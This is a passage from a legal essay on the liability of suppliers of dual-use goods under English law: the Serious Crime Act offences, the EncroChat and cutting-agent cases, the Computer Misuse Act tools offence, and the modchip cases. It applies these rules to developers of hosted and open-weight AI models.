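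English judges have noticed the difference too, but have not treated control as enough to create liability. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2009), a cosmetics company sued the online marketplace over goods that infringed its trade marks. Mr Justice Arnold, as quoted in legalguide.ie's *Intermediary Issues*, thought the case "rather different" from selling a machine that the buyer later misuses. He had some sympathy for the idea that eBay should accept liability and insure against it by charging sellers a premium. But he found that eBay did not share the sellers' liability, because it had no legal duty to prevent their infringements, and knowingly making them easier with the intention of profiting was not enough.

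In 2010, film companies won a copyright case against Newzbin, a website that indexed material on the Usenet discussion system. Newzbin had described itself as a "content agnostic" search engine like Google, according to Mondaq's *High Court Upholds Claim of Copyright Infringement in Internet Discussion System*. Mr Justice Kitchin found that it had authorised and procured its paying members' infringements, even though the film companies could not point to particular infringements by particular people. He did not read *Amstrad* as ruling out liability in such a case.

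Two years later, in the High Court of Justice's *Dramatico Entertainment Limited v British Sky Broadcasting Limited* (2012), Arnold applied Kitchin's approach to the operators of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. He considered the operators' relationship with users, the means of infringement they supplied, whether infringement was inevitable, how much control they had, and what they did to prevent it. He did not list whether the site had a lawful use as a factor. The operators removed listings whose names did not match their content, but they ridiculed copyright owners who asked them to remove anything. They also advised users on getting round court-ordered blocks. Arnold held that they had authorised the infringements and shared liability for them. Nobody argued the other side, since the operators were not parties and the internet providers did not attend the hearing, but the facts were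 so unfavourable to the operators that opposing arguments might have made little difference.

Together with eBay's success, these cases suggest that a supplier's control matters mainly as evidence of intent. When a supplier could easily stop a known misuse but chooses to help with it, a judge can infer that the supplier wants it to happen. Amstrad had no way to stop the misuse, so its inaction could not support that inference.

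### A hosted AI model compared

A general-purpose AI model easily meets the standard in *Sony* and *Cox*. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, says *Cox* may have implications for generative AI services. A developer that does not promote infringement seems well protected under that decision, at least in American copyright law. But the courts' reasons for excusing Amstrad and Cox apply less well to a developer that hosts its model.

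| Supply | What the supplier can see afterwards | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Amstrad's recorder | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cox's internet service | Which connection someone used, if it receives a notice | The whole connection |
| The Pirate Bay | Each listing | Each listing |
| Hosted AI model | Each request and the account that sent it | A single request or the whole account |
| Open weights | Nothing | Nothing |

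The argument about vetoes partly applies to AI. It is a good reason not to withdraw a whole model because some people misuse it. It is a weaker reason to answer a plainly criminal request, since the developer can refuse that request and still serve everyone else. By contrast, if Cox cut off a hospital's internet connection because one visitor had shared songs, everyone in the hospital lost access.

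Lord Templeman's point about the buyer's later decision applies less well to hosted AI models. The user still decides what to ask for, but the developer's computers carry out the request, and the developer has already chosen which requests the model should refuse. The developer can also know more than Cox did, because Cox learned of copyright infringement from other people, while an AI developer can examine a request before the model answers it, unless it has promised its customers not to look.

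Such controls will still miss some criminal requests and block some lawful ones, because the two can look the same. Suppose a developer receives a million requests a day, of which 100 come from people planning crimes. A classifier that blocks 90 of those and 1% of the rest will block almost 10,000 lawful requests a day. That burden is far smaller than losing the model, but it falls on people who have done nothing wrong, which the lenient test was meant to avoid.

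Basing responsibility on control can also encourage companies to give up control. Napster kept a central index of its users' files, and in 2001 an American appeals court held that it could be liable for failing to use that index to keep infringing files out. Napster could not comply with the resulting order, so it shut down. The companies in *Grokster* then designed their software without an index under their control so that they could not police its use. They lost because they had promoted infringement. The lack of control did not itself make them liable, and a more discreet company might have avoided liability with the same design.

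An AI developer could do something similar by publishing its model's weights, which would put it in Amstrad's position. There are respectable reasons to publish weights, and few developers would do it just to escape responsibility. But Amstrad could hardly have kept control of a cassette recorder after selling it, whereas a developer that hosts its model has control and would be giving it up. That loss of control is the main drawback of publishing the weights, so a developer that relied on *Amstrad* would be using the drawback to justify the decision.

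## Encrypted phones and drug-cutting agents: English law since 2008

Incitement did not cover a supplier who helped a criminal without encouraging him. Suppose a wholesaler sold a cocaine dealer powder for diluting his drugs, and the police arrested the dealer before he could use it. If the wholesaler had not encouraged the dealer, he had not incited a crime, and he could not be an accomplice to a crime that never happened. In its 2006 report *Inchoate liability for assisting and encouraging crime*, the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, proposed new offences to close this gap. The High Court later noted that the Commission had called the gap a "major defect of the common law".

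Parliament enacted much of the proposal as Part 2 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. Since October 2008, a person can be guilty of assisting a crime, as well as encouraging it, even if nobody goes on to commit it. This matters to suppliers because selling someone a tool usually assists them rather than encourages them. A prosecutor no longer has to find encouragement in a supplier's advertisements or conversations, but must prove what the supplier intended or believed.

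### The three offences

Sections 44, 45 and 46 all require an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" a crime, but they differ in the state of mind the prosecutor must prove.

| Offence | What the supplier must intend or believe | Example: lending a neighbour a crowbar |
|---|---|---|
| Section 44 | Intends to encourage or assist a crime | The lender wants the neighbour to burgle a shop |
| Section 45 | Believes that someone will commit a crime, and that the act will encourage or assist it | The lender doesn't care about the burglary but is sure that the neighbour will use the bar for it |
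| Section 46 | Believes that someone will commit one or more of several crimes, without knowing which, and that the act will encourage or assist at least one | The lender is sure that the neighbour will use the bar for either a burglary or a robbery |

The act can be quite ordinary. In *Scott*, a man used his own phone to keep in touch with a prisoner who had an illegal phone in his cell. There were 132 contacts or attempted contacts between the two phones in about a month. A district judge convicted Scott under section 45 of encouraging the prisoner to keep the phone, since a phone is of little use without someone to call. It did not matter whether the prisoner would have kept it anyway.

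Scott's lawyer objected that this reasoning would criminalise everyone who calls a prisoner's illegal phone. The High Court upheld the conviction and replied that the prosecutor must also prove that the caller held the required beliefs. A worried mother who knows nothing about prison life and makes one urgent call to her son may not hold those beliefs.

Under section 44, a supplier does not intend a crime merely because it was a foreseeable result of the sale. Sections 45 and 46 do not require the supplier to want the crime. If the Blackpool shopkeeper was sure that his customer would grow cannabis, he could not defend himself against a section 45 charge by claiming not to care what the customer did with the equipment.

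### The defence of acting reasonably

Section 50 provides a defence to all three offences. The supplier must prove that it was reasonable to act as he did in the circumstances he knew about or reasonably believed to exist. The factors in judging reasonableness include the seriousness of the expected crime, the supplier's claimed purpose, and any authority he claims to have had. According to the official notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, this list is not exhaustive.

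Suppose the police ask an informant to lend a gang his van so that officers can catch the gang during a robbery. He believes he is assisting a crime, but he has a respectable purpose and some authority for lending it. The loan would be much harder to defend if he knew that the gang planned a murder and that the police might arrive too late.

The lawful uses of a device are not on the list. A supplier could still rely on them as part of the circumstances, by arguing that it was reasonable to keep selling something that honest customers needed. That argument depends on how many honest customers there are, how much they need the device and how serious the crimes are, so the existence of some lawful use isn't enough.

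### The old examples under the new Act

In *James and Ashford*, selling meter-reversing devices to a middleman was not incitement. Under the 2007 Act, a maker who is sure that householders will use the devices to cheat their suppliers seems to be guilty, even if he works alone and never advertises. But the court must disregard the middleman's own offence of assisting the householders, so a prosecutor would have to show that the maker's act could assist the householders' fraud itself.

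Selling cannabis seeds may also have become riskier. In *Jones*, Lord Justice Leveson remarked that selling them was not illegal, but he was deciding a case about the old offence. A seller who says nothing but is sure that a customer will plant the seeds now appears to satisfy section 45.

Motorists may lawfully use radar detectors, so a shop that sells one is no longer helping anyone to break the licensing rules. But speeding is an offence, and under the *Serious Crime Act 2007* assisting a crime includes taking steps to "reduce the possibility of criminal proceedings" for it, which is what a detector is supposed to do. A shop that sold a detector to a customer it was sure would speed might therefore be assisting the speeding. A court could well be reluctant to go that far, or could find that the shop had acted reasonably. Still, the device's lawful use would not settle the question, as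 it probably would have done under the old law.

The change also protects some sellers of disreputable goods. A shop assistant who sells a meter-reversing box, honestly believing that it monitors electricity use, commits none of the three offences, even if the box has no lawful use.

### Cutting agents

Two defendants ran a business that supplied chemicals including the local anaesthetics benzocaine and lignocaine, and hydrochloric and sulphuric acid, which have many industrial uses. Dealers also use such chemicals as cutting agents, to bulk out cocaine and other drugs. The prosecution charged the two men under section 46, alleging that they knowingly supplied drug dealers and regional distributors. They replied that the business was legitimate.

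The Court of Appeal heard *S & H v R* (2011) before the trial, so it had to treat the facts as allegations. The defendants argued that section 46 was too vague to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal offences to be reasonably clear. The court found the section very complex, but not too vague once interpreted.

Their interpretation matters to anyone who sells to the public. Because the Act uses the word "will", the judges rejected the prosecution's argument that a supplier need only believe that a customer *might* commit one of the crimes. But they held that the supplier does not need to know who will commit the crime, who the victim will be, or even that the act is illegal.

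They also held that prosecutors should normally bring a separate charge for each crime the supplier might have assisted. When the case returned to the Court of Appeal in *Regina v Sadique (Omar)* (2013), the court disagreed and allowed a single charge to cover several crimes.

The defendants also complained that section 46 made criminals of people who were trying to trade lawfully. The Court of Appeal answered that holding traders responsible for helping their customers to commit crimes was nothing new, and cited *NCB v Gamble*, from 1959. In that case the National Coal Board's weighbridge operator let a loaded coal lorry leave after finding that it was illegally overweight. The Board was guilty of helping the haulier to break the law, even though coal has obvious lawful uses.

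The chemicals' lawful uses still mattered as evidence of what the defendants knew. Police had traced eleven customers who, according to the prosecution, were drug dealers. The court thought that the defendants were more likely to have known what the chemicals were for if many of their customers were dealers, and less likely to have known about "the odd bad apple" if they could show many legitimate customers. The prosecution alleged that the defendants had no client list, no record of deliveries and no licence to sell pharmaceutical ingredients, so they might have found it hard to show many legitimate customers.

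This is much closer to the substantial-use reading of the lawful-use test than to the reading on which any conceivable lawful use is enough. But it differs from both, because a seller with many criminal customers is innocent if he doesn't realise what they are doing. The judges insisted that, without evidence that the defendants knew about their customers' drug dealing, the jury would have to ignore it when deciding what the defendants believed.

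The penalties can be severe, since the maximum sentence is generally the same as for the crime the supplier assisted. LCCSA's *R v MARK WATLING (2012)* (2012) reports on an importer who supplied large quantities of benzocaine for cutting cocaine. The Court of Appeal approved a starting point of 15 years in prison for six counts under section 45.

### EncroChat handsets

Jason Russo managed a Kwik Fit car repair garage in Luton. From late 2019 he and two of its workers, Jamil Ahmed and Mohammed Miah, also supplied EncroChat phones, which had a highly encrypted messaging service that worked only with other EncroChat phones. A school friend of Russo's, whom the judges called Staunch, found the customers. By June 2020, when police gained access to EncroChat's server, the men had supplied more than 50 phones at about £1,500 each, including a six-month subscription.

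In December 2023 a jury convicted Russo, Ahmed and Miah of conspiring to commit the section 46 offence by assisting drug suppliers, and acquitted another Kwik Fit employee. The Court of Appeal rejected the three men's appeals in *R v Jason Russo & Ors* (2025).

The evidence of what the men knew began with the phones. Messages deleted themselves after a set time, and someone could wipe a handset remotely if the wrong person got hold of it. The handsets had no Wi-Fi and did less than a basic smartphone, yet cost far more. The men knew about these features because they used EncroChat handsets themselves. They delivered the phones by hand, sometimes several at a time, at prearranged meeting places away from their homes and the garage, and customers paid in cash. The men took the cash, on occasion tens of thousands of pounds at once, to Staunch's mother's home or to a shop in London.

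Many of these facts could each have an innocent explanation. A company director might want a phone that the company could wipe after a theft, and plenty of honest traders take cash. All of them together are harder to explain innocently. There was also more direct evidence against Russo. A customer named Bashir had written to him about supplying drugs and sent him a photograph of a large quantity of cocaine.

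Ahmed and Miah argued that the evidence did not show they knew what the phones were for. Both had been involved in exchanges with a man later convicted of conspiring to supply cocaine, but there were no explicit messages among the sellers about their customers' business. The Court of Appeal held that the jury could infer knowledge from the phones and the secretive way the men sold them, and also that the three had talked about the market they were serving. That second inference seems fair for friends who ran a business together, but it would be much weaker for a courier who delivered one parcel.

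French authorities had given British police data on more than 7,400 EncroChat accounts, and the court noted that there was no evidence of anyone using a handset for anything but crime. The handset would still have passed the most lenient version of the lawful-use test, since a journalist and a source could each have bought one. Police searching a mass of messages for crimes also have little reason to record harmless ones. But the court treated the phones' features as evidence of what these sellers knew about their own customers, so the appeal did not depend on whether any EncroChat user was honest. At least ten of the sellers' customers were later convicted of conspiring to supply Class A drugs, the most serious legal category.

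The guilty belief depends on how the seller expects the phone to be used. Someone who sold the same handset believing that all the buyers were company directors would not have had it, but someone who sold a drug dealer an ordinary smartphone, sure that he would use it to arrange deliveries, might well have.

The appeals also raised three legal arguments, all of which failed:

- **An agreement to help.** The men relied on *Kenning*, which had ruled out conspiracies merely to aid and abet a crime. The judges distinguished it because the section 46 offence is complete as soon as the supplier does the act, whatever the customer does next. People can therefore conspire to commit it.
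- **What a phone can assist.** The men argued that a phone helps dealers only to agree to supply drugs. If so, they could not be guilty, because a court must disregard conspiracies when deciding what an act could assist under section 46. The judges replied that an organiser may never touch the drugs, and that for such a person secure communication is an essential part of supplying them.
- **Knowing the future.** The men said that nobody can know that someone else will commit a crime. The judges thought that the real question for the jury was whether the men knew that their customers were supplying drugs. They added that a firm belief about the future would have been enough.

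On the first argument, the prosecution had cited a leading criminal law textbook in support of the charge. But the textbook's editors wrote that a conspiracy to commit the section 46 offence stretches liability so far that "one begins to ask where criminal liability ends". The Court of Appeal declined to say whether this criticism was fair. It thought the conspiracy charge was unnecessary anyway, because the prosecution could have treated the repeated sales as a single offence under section 46.

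### A developer with millions of users

Suppose a developer offers a general-purpose AI model to 50 million people. Its classifier blocks requests that look criminal, but the developer knows that some users will still get help with fraud. If one user in a million does, that is about 50 people. The developer doesn't know who they are and would close their accounts if it did.

Section 44 does not apply, because the developer doesn't intend any fraud and foreseeing it is not enough. Section 46 is harder to rule out. (If the developer is sure about fraud in particular, section 45 raises much the same problem.)

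Supplying the model is an act capable of assisting fraud if, for example, the model can write an email that convincingly appears to come from a bank. The developer might reply that the marginal risk, the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do, is tiny because fraudsters could easily get the same help elsewhere. *Scott* suggests that this reply would not help at this stage, because it made no difference in that case whether the prisoner would have kept his phone anyway.

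The developer also believes that the fraudsters will act dishonestly and that the model will assist them. If the developer is a company, a prosecutor would have to show that someone senior enough to represent it in law held these beliefs. That might not be difficult if the company's safety reports estimated the number of fraudsters.

The main uncertainty is whether statistical certainty counts as a belief that someone "will" commit a crime. The wording seems to cover statistical certainty. *S & H* established that the supplier doesn't need to know who the criminal is, and *Russo* confirmed that the prosecution doesn't need to identify the people the supplier assisted.

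The best counterargument is that the developer believes only that each user *might* commit fraud, at odds of a million to one against. In *S & H*, "might" was not enough. Whether this argument succeeds depends on what counts as the developer's act. The developer is innocent if the supply to each user is a separate act, but if the whole service is one act, it is certain to assist somebody's fraud.

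This problem can arise in a much smaller business. Suppose a phone seller has 50 customers and thinks each has an independent 10% chance of being a drug dealer. He doesn't strongly suspect any particular customer, but the chance that at least one is a dealer is about 99.5%.

The Act allows a court to treat a "course of conduct" as one act. In *Russo*, the Court of Appeal took this phrase to mean "a series of acts demonstrating a continuity of purpose". The purpose in that case was to assist drug suppliers. An AI developer's purpose is to serve its customers generally, so a court could reasonably refuse to treat its separate supplies as one act. That reasoning would be less help to a developer that publishes open weights, because the publication is a single act and the developer may be certain when it uploads the files that somebody will use them for crime.

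The remark in *S & H* about legitimate customers doesn't settle the matter either. If the developer gains another million honest users, it is no more likely to know about any particular fraudster, but it still has the same fraudsters and is just as certain that they exist.

If statistical certainty is enough, supermarkets that sell kitchen knives and companies that run phone networks also satisfy section 46, and only the reasonableness defence protects them. This is a good reason to doubt that a court would accept statistical certainty as enough. In *Scott*, the judges relied on the required beliefs to separate culpable people from innocent ones. This test clears the worried mother, who lacks those beliefs, but a large supplier can have them without doing anything most people would consider wrong.

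Lawyers have complained about the breadth of these offences from the start. Storey (2022), in *Encouraging the Continuation of a Pre-Existing Offence Under the Serious Crime Act*, quotes David Ormerod and Rudi Fortson, who called them "an interpretative nightmare and a prosecutor's dream". He also notes that relatively few appeals have explored what the provisions mean, and that most Court of Appeal cases were about sentencing. The Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) called the legislation "tortuous". According to the University of Cambridge (2013), two of whose professors gave evidence, the committee recommended that the government reform or replace the offences if the number of appeals increased.

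A developer based abroad would face the same questions, because the *Serious Crime Act 2007* can apply wherever the supplier is, provided they know or believe that the crime *might* take place at least partly in England or Wales. The official notes give the example of someone in Belgium who emails a person in London, encouraging him to plant a bomb. Online services established in the European Economic Area can be prosecuted only if this is necessary and proportionate on public policy grounds, a protection that a developer established only in California doesn't have.

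### Would the developer have acted reasonably?

If section 46 does apply, the developer would have to prove that supplying the model was reasonable. It could point to the millions of people who use the model lawfully, its efforts to block fraud, and how little the model adds to what fraudsters can do. Section 50 doesn't list these factors, but a court can still consider them. The developer's purpose, which is listed, would also help. Official authority probably wouldn't help unless a public body had approved the release.

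The defence looks strong for ordinary fraud. It would be weaker if the developer believed that one of the 50 million users would get decisive help with a biological weapon, because that crime is much more serious. There would be just as many lawful users and far fewer criminals, but the release would be much harder to call reasonable without better safeguards.

The defence also allows for reasonable mistakes. Suppose the developer tests its classifier carefully and concludes that it blocks nearly all requests for help with weapons, but a flaw in the tests has hidden many failures. The court would judge the release on what the developer believed, if that belief was reasonable. A developer that had ignored warnings about the tests would have trouble proving that its belief was reasonable.

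The developer would be in a much worse position if it learned that a particular account belonged to a fraudster and kept serving it for the subscription fee. It would then believe that an identifiable customer would commit fraud with its help, which is close to a straightforward section 45 offence. Section 45 doesn't require intent, unlike the American copyright law applied in *Cox*, under which continuing to supply known infringers was not enough for liability. The developer would also struggle to show that it acted reasonably if it could have closed that one account without affecting anyone else.

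A developer can't cut off users of open weights by closing their accounts. It would have to defend its decision to publish on what it knew and believed at the time, including that it couldn't stop anyone later. What it learns after publication may still make it harder to justify leaving the files up for download.

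## Hacking tools and console chips: laws that ask for the main purpose

The offences of encouraging or assisting cover every kind of crime. Parliament also created a narrower offence for people who make or supply hacking tools, through *Part 5 Miscellaneous* of the Police and Justice Act 2006, which added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

Hacking tools are a harder problem than meter-reversing boxes because security testers and criminals need much the same software. A bank may hire a tester to break into its network and report how she did it. She does roughly what a thief would do, but with the bank's permission.

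### Section 3A

The offence builds on three others in the same Act: gaining access to a computer without authority (section 1), impairing a computer without authority (section 3), and unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage (section 3ZA). Under the current text, headed *Computer misuse offences*, a person commits the tools offence by doing any of the following:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering an article, **intending** that someone use it to commit or assist one of those three offences;
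- supplying or offering an article, **believing** that someone is likely to use it in that way;
- obtaining an article, intending to use it in that way or to pass it on for such use.

An article can be a program or data, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Suppose a programmer writes software that guesses passwords. If she keeps it, she is guilty only if she made it for a crime. If she sells it to a man she thinks will probably use it on his former employer, she is guilty even if she hopes he won't. A prosecutor no longer has to show that she encouraged him, which the old law used against the cable-television supplier in *Maxwell-King* required.

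The belief version is wider than the general offences in two ways. The supplier need only believe that criminal use is likely, whereas sections 45 and 46 of the 2007 Act require a belief that someone *will* commit a crime. It also has no defence of acting reasonably. The Earl of Erroll, an independent peer, told the House of Lords that there was "no defence against being a good guy", and that Parliament had accepted the offence because it could otherwise do nothing about freely available hacking tools (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

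That is a slight exaggeration. A tester who has the bank's permission to break in commits no offence, so a colleague who supplies her software isn't helping with one. A supplier who publishes a tool for everybody faces the most legal risk.

Suppose 100,000 people download a security program, and its developer expects 1% of them to use it for break-ins. The statutory section doesn't settle whether the "article" is each copy or the program as a whole. If it is the copy, the developer is innocent, because any particular copy is unlikely to be used criminally. If it is the program, the developer expects 1,000 intruders and is probably guilty, as are the developers of most popular security tools.

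Section 3A also contains no main-purpose test. An ordinary laptop counts as an "article", so lending one to a hacker can be an offence. The purpose a tool was made for matters only as evidence of what its supplier intended or believed.

### How prosecutors tell the tools apart

English practice considers main purpose through guidance for prosecutors. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime* warns them that some programs have both legitimate and criminal uses. Its *Computer Misuse Act* advises them to decide whether criminal use was likely by looking at what the tool does and what thought the suspect gave to who would use it. For example, they can look at whether the suspect sent it to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" or posted it openly. They must prove that the suspect believed, not merely suspected, that criminal use was likely.

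The guidance then lists five questions, which are easiest to understand when applied to two different tools. The first is a network scanner, which sends messages to the addresses on a network and lists the machines that answer and the services they offer. An administrator can use it to find a forgotten server, or an intruder to choose a target. The second is a kit, sold on a criminal forum, that breaks into computers through known flaws and hides from antivirus software.

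| Question | Common network scanner | Kit sold on a criminal forum |
|---|---|---|
| Did its maker develop it primarily, deliberately and solely for computer misuse? | No, its maker wanted to map networks | Very probably, going by the sales pitch |
| Is it widely available commercially, through legitimate channels? | Legitimate channels, but often free | No |
| Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes? | Yes, every working day | No, apart from a few researchers who study it |
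| Does it have a substantial installation base? | Yes | Possibly, but on victims' computers |
| How does the criminal use compare with the original purpose? | The intruder has misused a general tool | The buyer has used it as the seller meant |

The questions give sensible answers here, but these are easy cases. Professional security testers also buy software that breaks into computers and avoids detection, because their clients want to know whether anyone would notice a real attack. Such a product may do much the same things as the kit. The differences are in how the seller describes it and whether they vet their customers.

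New tools also do badly. A researcher who finds a software flaw may publish a short program that demonstrates it, so that the software's maker takes the problem seriously. On its first day, the program has no sales, established lawful use or installed base, and its open release also counts against it. Only the questions about purpose and context help, even if the researcher acted entirely in the public interest.

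The first question is also oddly worded, since something can be made primarily for crime without being made solely for crime. A kit's author could say that he sometimes used it to test his own computer. This shouldn't protect him from conviction, because the questions are only a guide to how likely criminal use was. Favourable answers also wouldn't protect someone who supplied the scanner to a man who had just said he would break into a hospital's network.

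Prosecutors may be able to bring other charges. If a kit steals bank details, its seller may have committed the offence of supplying an article for use in fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. The guidance also describes a teenager who wrote a program for flooding websites with traffic, used it himself and sold it to others. The program was used in 1.7 million attacks. He admitted offences under sections 1 and 3 as well as concealing criminal property, and the Court of Appeal reduced his sentence from two years' detention to 21 months.

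### The Budapest Convention and the German court

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, requires countries to criminalise producing, selling and distributing devices, including programs, that are "designed or adapted primarily" for committing computer offences. Suppliers commit a crime only if they act without right and intend someone to use the device for such an offence. The article expressly excludes work done for authorised testing or to protect a computer system.

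According to the convention's official explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only devices designed exclusively for crime, but decided that this would make prosecutions too difficult, since a defendant can nearly always point to some other use. They also rejected covering every device and relying on intent alone. They compromised on the word "primarily", which they expected would usually exclude dual-use tools.

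The first rejected option is close to the most lenient reading of the lawful-use test. Section 3A resembles the second, and its belief version goes further because it doesn't require intent. The convention sets a minimum, so the United Kingdom was free to do this.

Germany implemented the same article in 2007 through section 202c of its criminal code, which covers programs "whose purpose" is to commit certain computer offences. The section omits the word "primarily", and security professionals feared that it would cover their ordinary tools. Complainants including the manager of a security company and a university teacher challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court.

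In May 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because it thought the section did not put the complainants at risk. It held that the section covers a program only if someone developed or altered it with the intention that it be used for crime, and if there are outward signs of that intention, for instance in the program's design or the way the maker sells it. It is not enough that a program is suitable, or even especially suitable, for committing a crime. Testers sometimes also need genuine criminal software, and the court reasoned that they are not preparing an offence when they use it with the permission of the computer's owner.

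Under the German rule, the network scanner is lawful even if its author knows that many intruders use it, whereas in England that knowledge could support a charge. The German rule gives toolmakers more certainty, but it may be hard to convict a seller who keeps quiet about a kit's purpose and adds a few legitimate features.

The argument in Germany continued after the decision. In August 2026 the country's computing society published *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a call for reform that also covers the offences of gaining access to data. A rule that protects tools does little for a researcher who risks prosecution for using them on somebody else's system.

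### Console chips

Copyright law contains a clearer main-purpose test. Neil Higgs ran a business called Mr Modchips, which sold and fitted modification chips for games consoles. A console normally checks each disc for a code that people can't practically copy, and it won't play pirated games, which lack the code. The chip bypasses this check.

Section 296ZB of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes it an offence to sell a device "primarily designed, produced, or adapted" for getting round "effective technological measures". A jury in Bristol convicted Higgs of 26 offences in October 2007. The Court of Appeal quashed all the convictions in June 2008, in *Higgs v R*.

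The deciding issue in the appeal was whether the console's check was an "effective technological measure", meaning one that prevents or restricts copyright infringement. What the chips were primarily designed to do was fairly obvious and did not decide the case. The check didn't stop anyone copying a disc, but the prosecution argued that it discouraged piracy because few people would buy a copy that wouldn't play. The judges held that general discouragement was not enough and that the measure had to physically prevent an infringement.

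They also explained how the prosecution could probably have won. When someone plays a pirated game, the console copies parts of it into its memory. That copying is itself an infringement, and the check physically prevents it. But the prosecution had not made this argument to the jury, so the judges called Higgs "a fortunate man". In 2009, in *R v Gilham*, the Court of Appeal upheld another modchip seller's conviction after the prosecution had relied on this copying.

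A main-purpose test therefore still requires a prosecutor to identify exactly which unlawful act the purpose serves. The purpose of the chips in *Higgs* was obvious, as was the purpose of a radar detector, but the law depended on a less obvious act, which was copying into memory for the chips and using a receiver without a licence for the detector.

The European directive behind section 296ZB covers a device if someone promotes it for circumvention, if it has only a limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention, or if its maker primarily designed it for circumvention. These three tests roughly correspond to the seller's advertising, the buyers' behaviour and the maker's design. The British offence of selling a device uses only the design test, so a seller can't avoid liability by advertising a console chip for playing games imported from Japan.

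Even so, evidence about buyers can help show what a device is for. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the European Court of Justice told an Italian court to consider how people actually used such devices, including how often they used them without infringing copyright. Considering actual use makes the test fairer to a maker whose customers turn out to be mostly honest, but it gives the maker less guidance before the first sale.

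### The objection from security researchers

Researchers complain that British law deters work that would make computers safer. The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group, argued in its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) that the Computer Misuse Act inadvertently criminalises research into software flaws. Ben Spencer, an opposition MP, told a parliamentary committee in February that the risk of prosecution had created a "chilling effect", so talent was leaving and flaws were going unnoticed.

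Research that nobody does is difficult to measure, and much of the evidence comes from companies that would benefit from a change. But some of them have reportedly moved sensitive work abroad, which is stronger evidence than a general complaint. Prosecutors' discretion offers limited reassurance, because the public interest factors in the guidance include the damage done and whether the suspect acted mainly for money, but not whether the suspect was trying to improve security. In *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'*, the campaign objected to an earlier revision of the guidance.

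The government accepts part of the argument. In the February debate, transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan agreed that a defence could help researchers find and report flaws. He said the Home Office was developing a "limited defence" to section 1, the offence of unauthorised access. He did not mention section 3A. A toolmaker might still benefit indirectly, because supplying software for access that is no longer an offence would not assist a crime.

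Opponents worry that criminals would use the same defence. A proposal debated in the Lords in March would have protected people whose actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest. Lord Fuller called it "a hackers' charter" and feared that people would use AI to automate intrusions and then claim to have acted in the public interest (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Baroness Coffey supported the part about preventing crime but thought the public interest too vague. Her distinction seems sensible, because a court can more easily examine whether a particular search helped to prevent a crime than weigh the public interest in general.

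The government announced in May 2026 that it would reform the Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published that month, described a very narrow defence for researchers. It would cover only scanning internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop when they found a flaw, without checking that it was real. They would need an accreditation held by only about 300 people in a sector that employs nearly 70,000. They would also have to do the tests personally, and the plans did not address tests done by AI agents. The Home Office replied that it had to balance legitimate research against national security and was still refining the proposal.

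In July, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the National Security Bill, which is to include the reform, as forthcoming. The same package includes Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would restrict what suspected or convicted hackers may do. Because these orders would apply to people instead of tools, they would not depend on what a tool is for. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that they are due in late 2027 or early 2028.

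### A capability that nobody designed

A main-purpose test catches products that pass the lawful-use test too easily. A security tester could run a hacking kit made for criminals on her own network, and the owner of a modified console could play a genuine imported game. If any conceivable lawful use were enough, these uses would protect the sellers of both products from liability, but they don't under a main-purpose test.

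This works because the maker of a narrow tool has to decide what it is for, and usually leaves evidence of that decision in the design or the advertising. But the developer of a general-purpose AI model may train it to be better at programming in general and find that it has also become good at breaking into computers. The model still passes both tests, since it has lawful uses and nobody built it mainly for crime. It would also do well on the prosecutors' questions about commercial availability and lawful use, even if it were far more useful to an intruder than the kit.

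If someone later adapts the model for computer break-ins, a court can again examine purpose, though the original model's danger doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. Parliament relied on the purpose of such adaptations in 2026, when it legislated on AI image generators adapted for abuse.

The belief version of section 3A might still apply to such a model. A model's weights are data, so they can be an article, and a developer that publishes them may well believe that somebody is likely to use them for hacking. Whether that belief is enough depends on whether the test applies to each copy or to the publication as a whole, which is as uncertain here as it is for the downloaded security program. If the test applies to the publication as a whole, the developer could not argue that the model's lawful users made publication reasonable, because section 3A has no reasonableness defence.

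## AI image generators adapted for abuse

An image model adapted to make child sexual abuse images is probably the best candidate for an AI capability with no legitimate purpose. Image models produce pictures from a written description, and many can also alter a photograph. Most people use them for things like advertisements, book covers and jokes. The adapted model exists to make pictures that are a crime to make, own or share, so it should fail the lawful-use test if any AI capability does.

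### Why the government wanted a new offence

Parliament banned these adapted models in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, offenders take off-the-shelf models and train them further on large quantities of abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the resulting models to other offenders at a significant profit. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online, discovered a web page linking to adapted models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims.

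The abuse images these generators produced were already illegal, but owning the models was not, because a model is a file of numbers rather than a picture.

The gap was probably narrower than this suggests. Someone who trains a model on abuse images must first possess those images, which is a crime. A seller who was sure that his customers would make such pictures was presumably already guilty of assisting them under the Serious Crime Act 2007. The hardest person to prosecute was a customer who had downloaded an adapted model but had not yet made any pictures, or had left none for the police to find.

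The government also pointed to a rapid increase in AI-generated material. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385%, which implies that it found 13 the year before. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF used these figures to urge the European Union to act.

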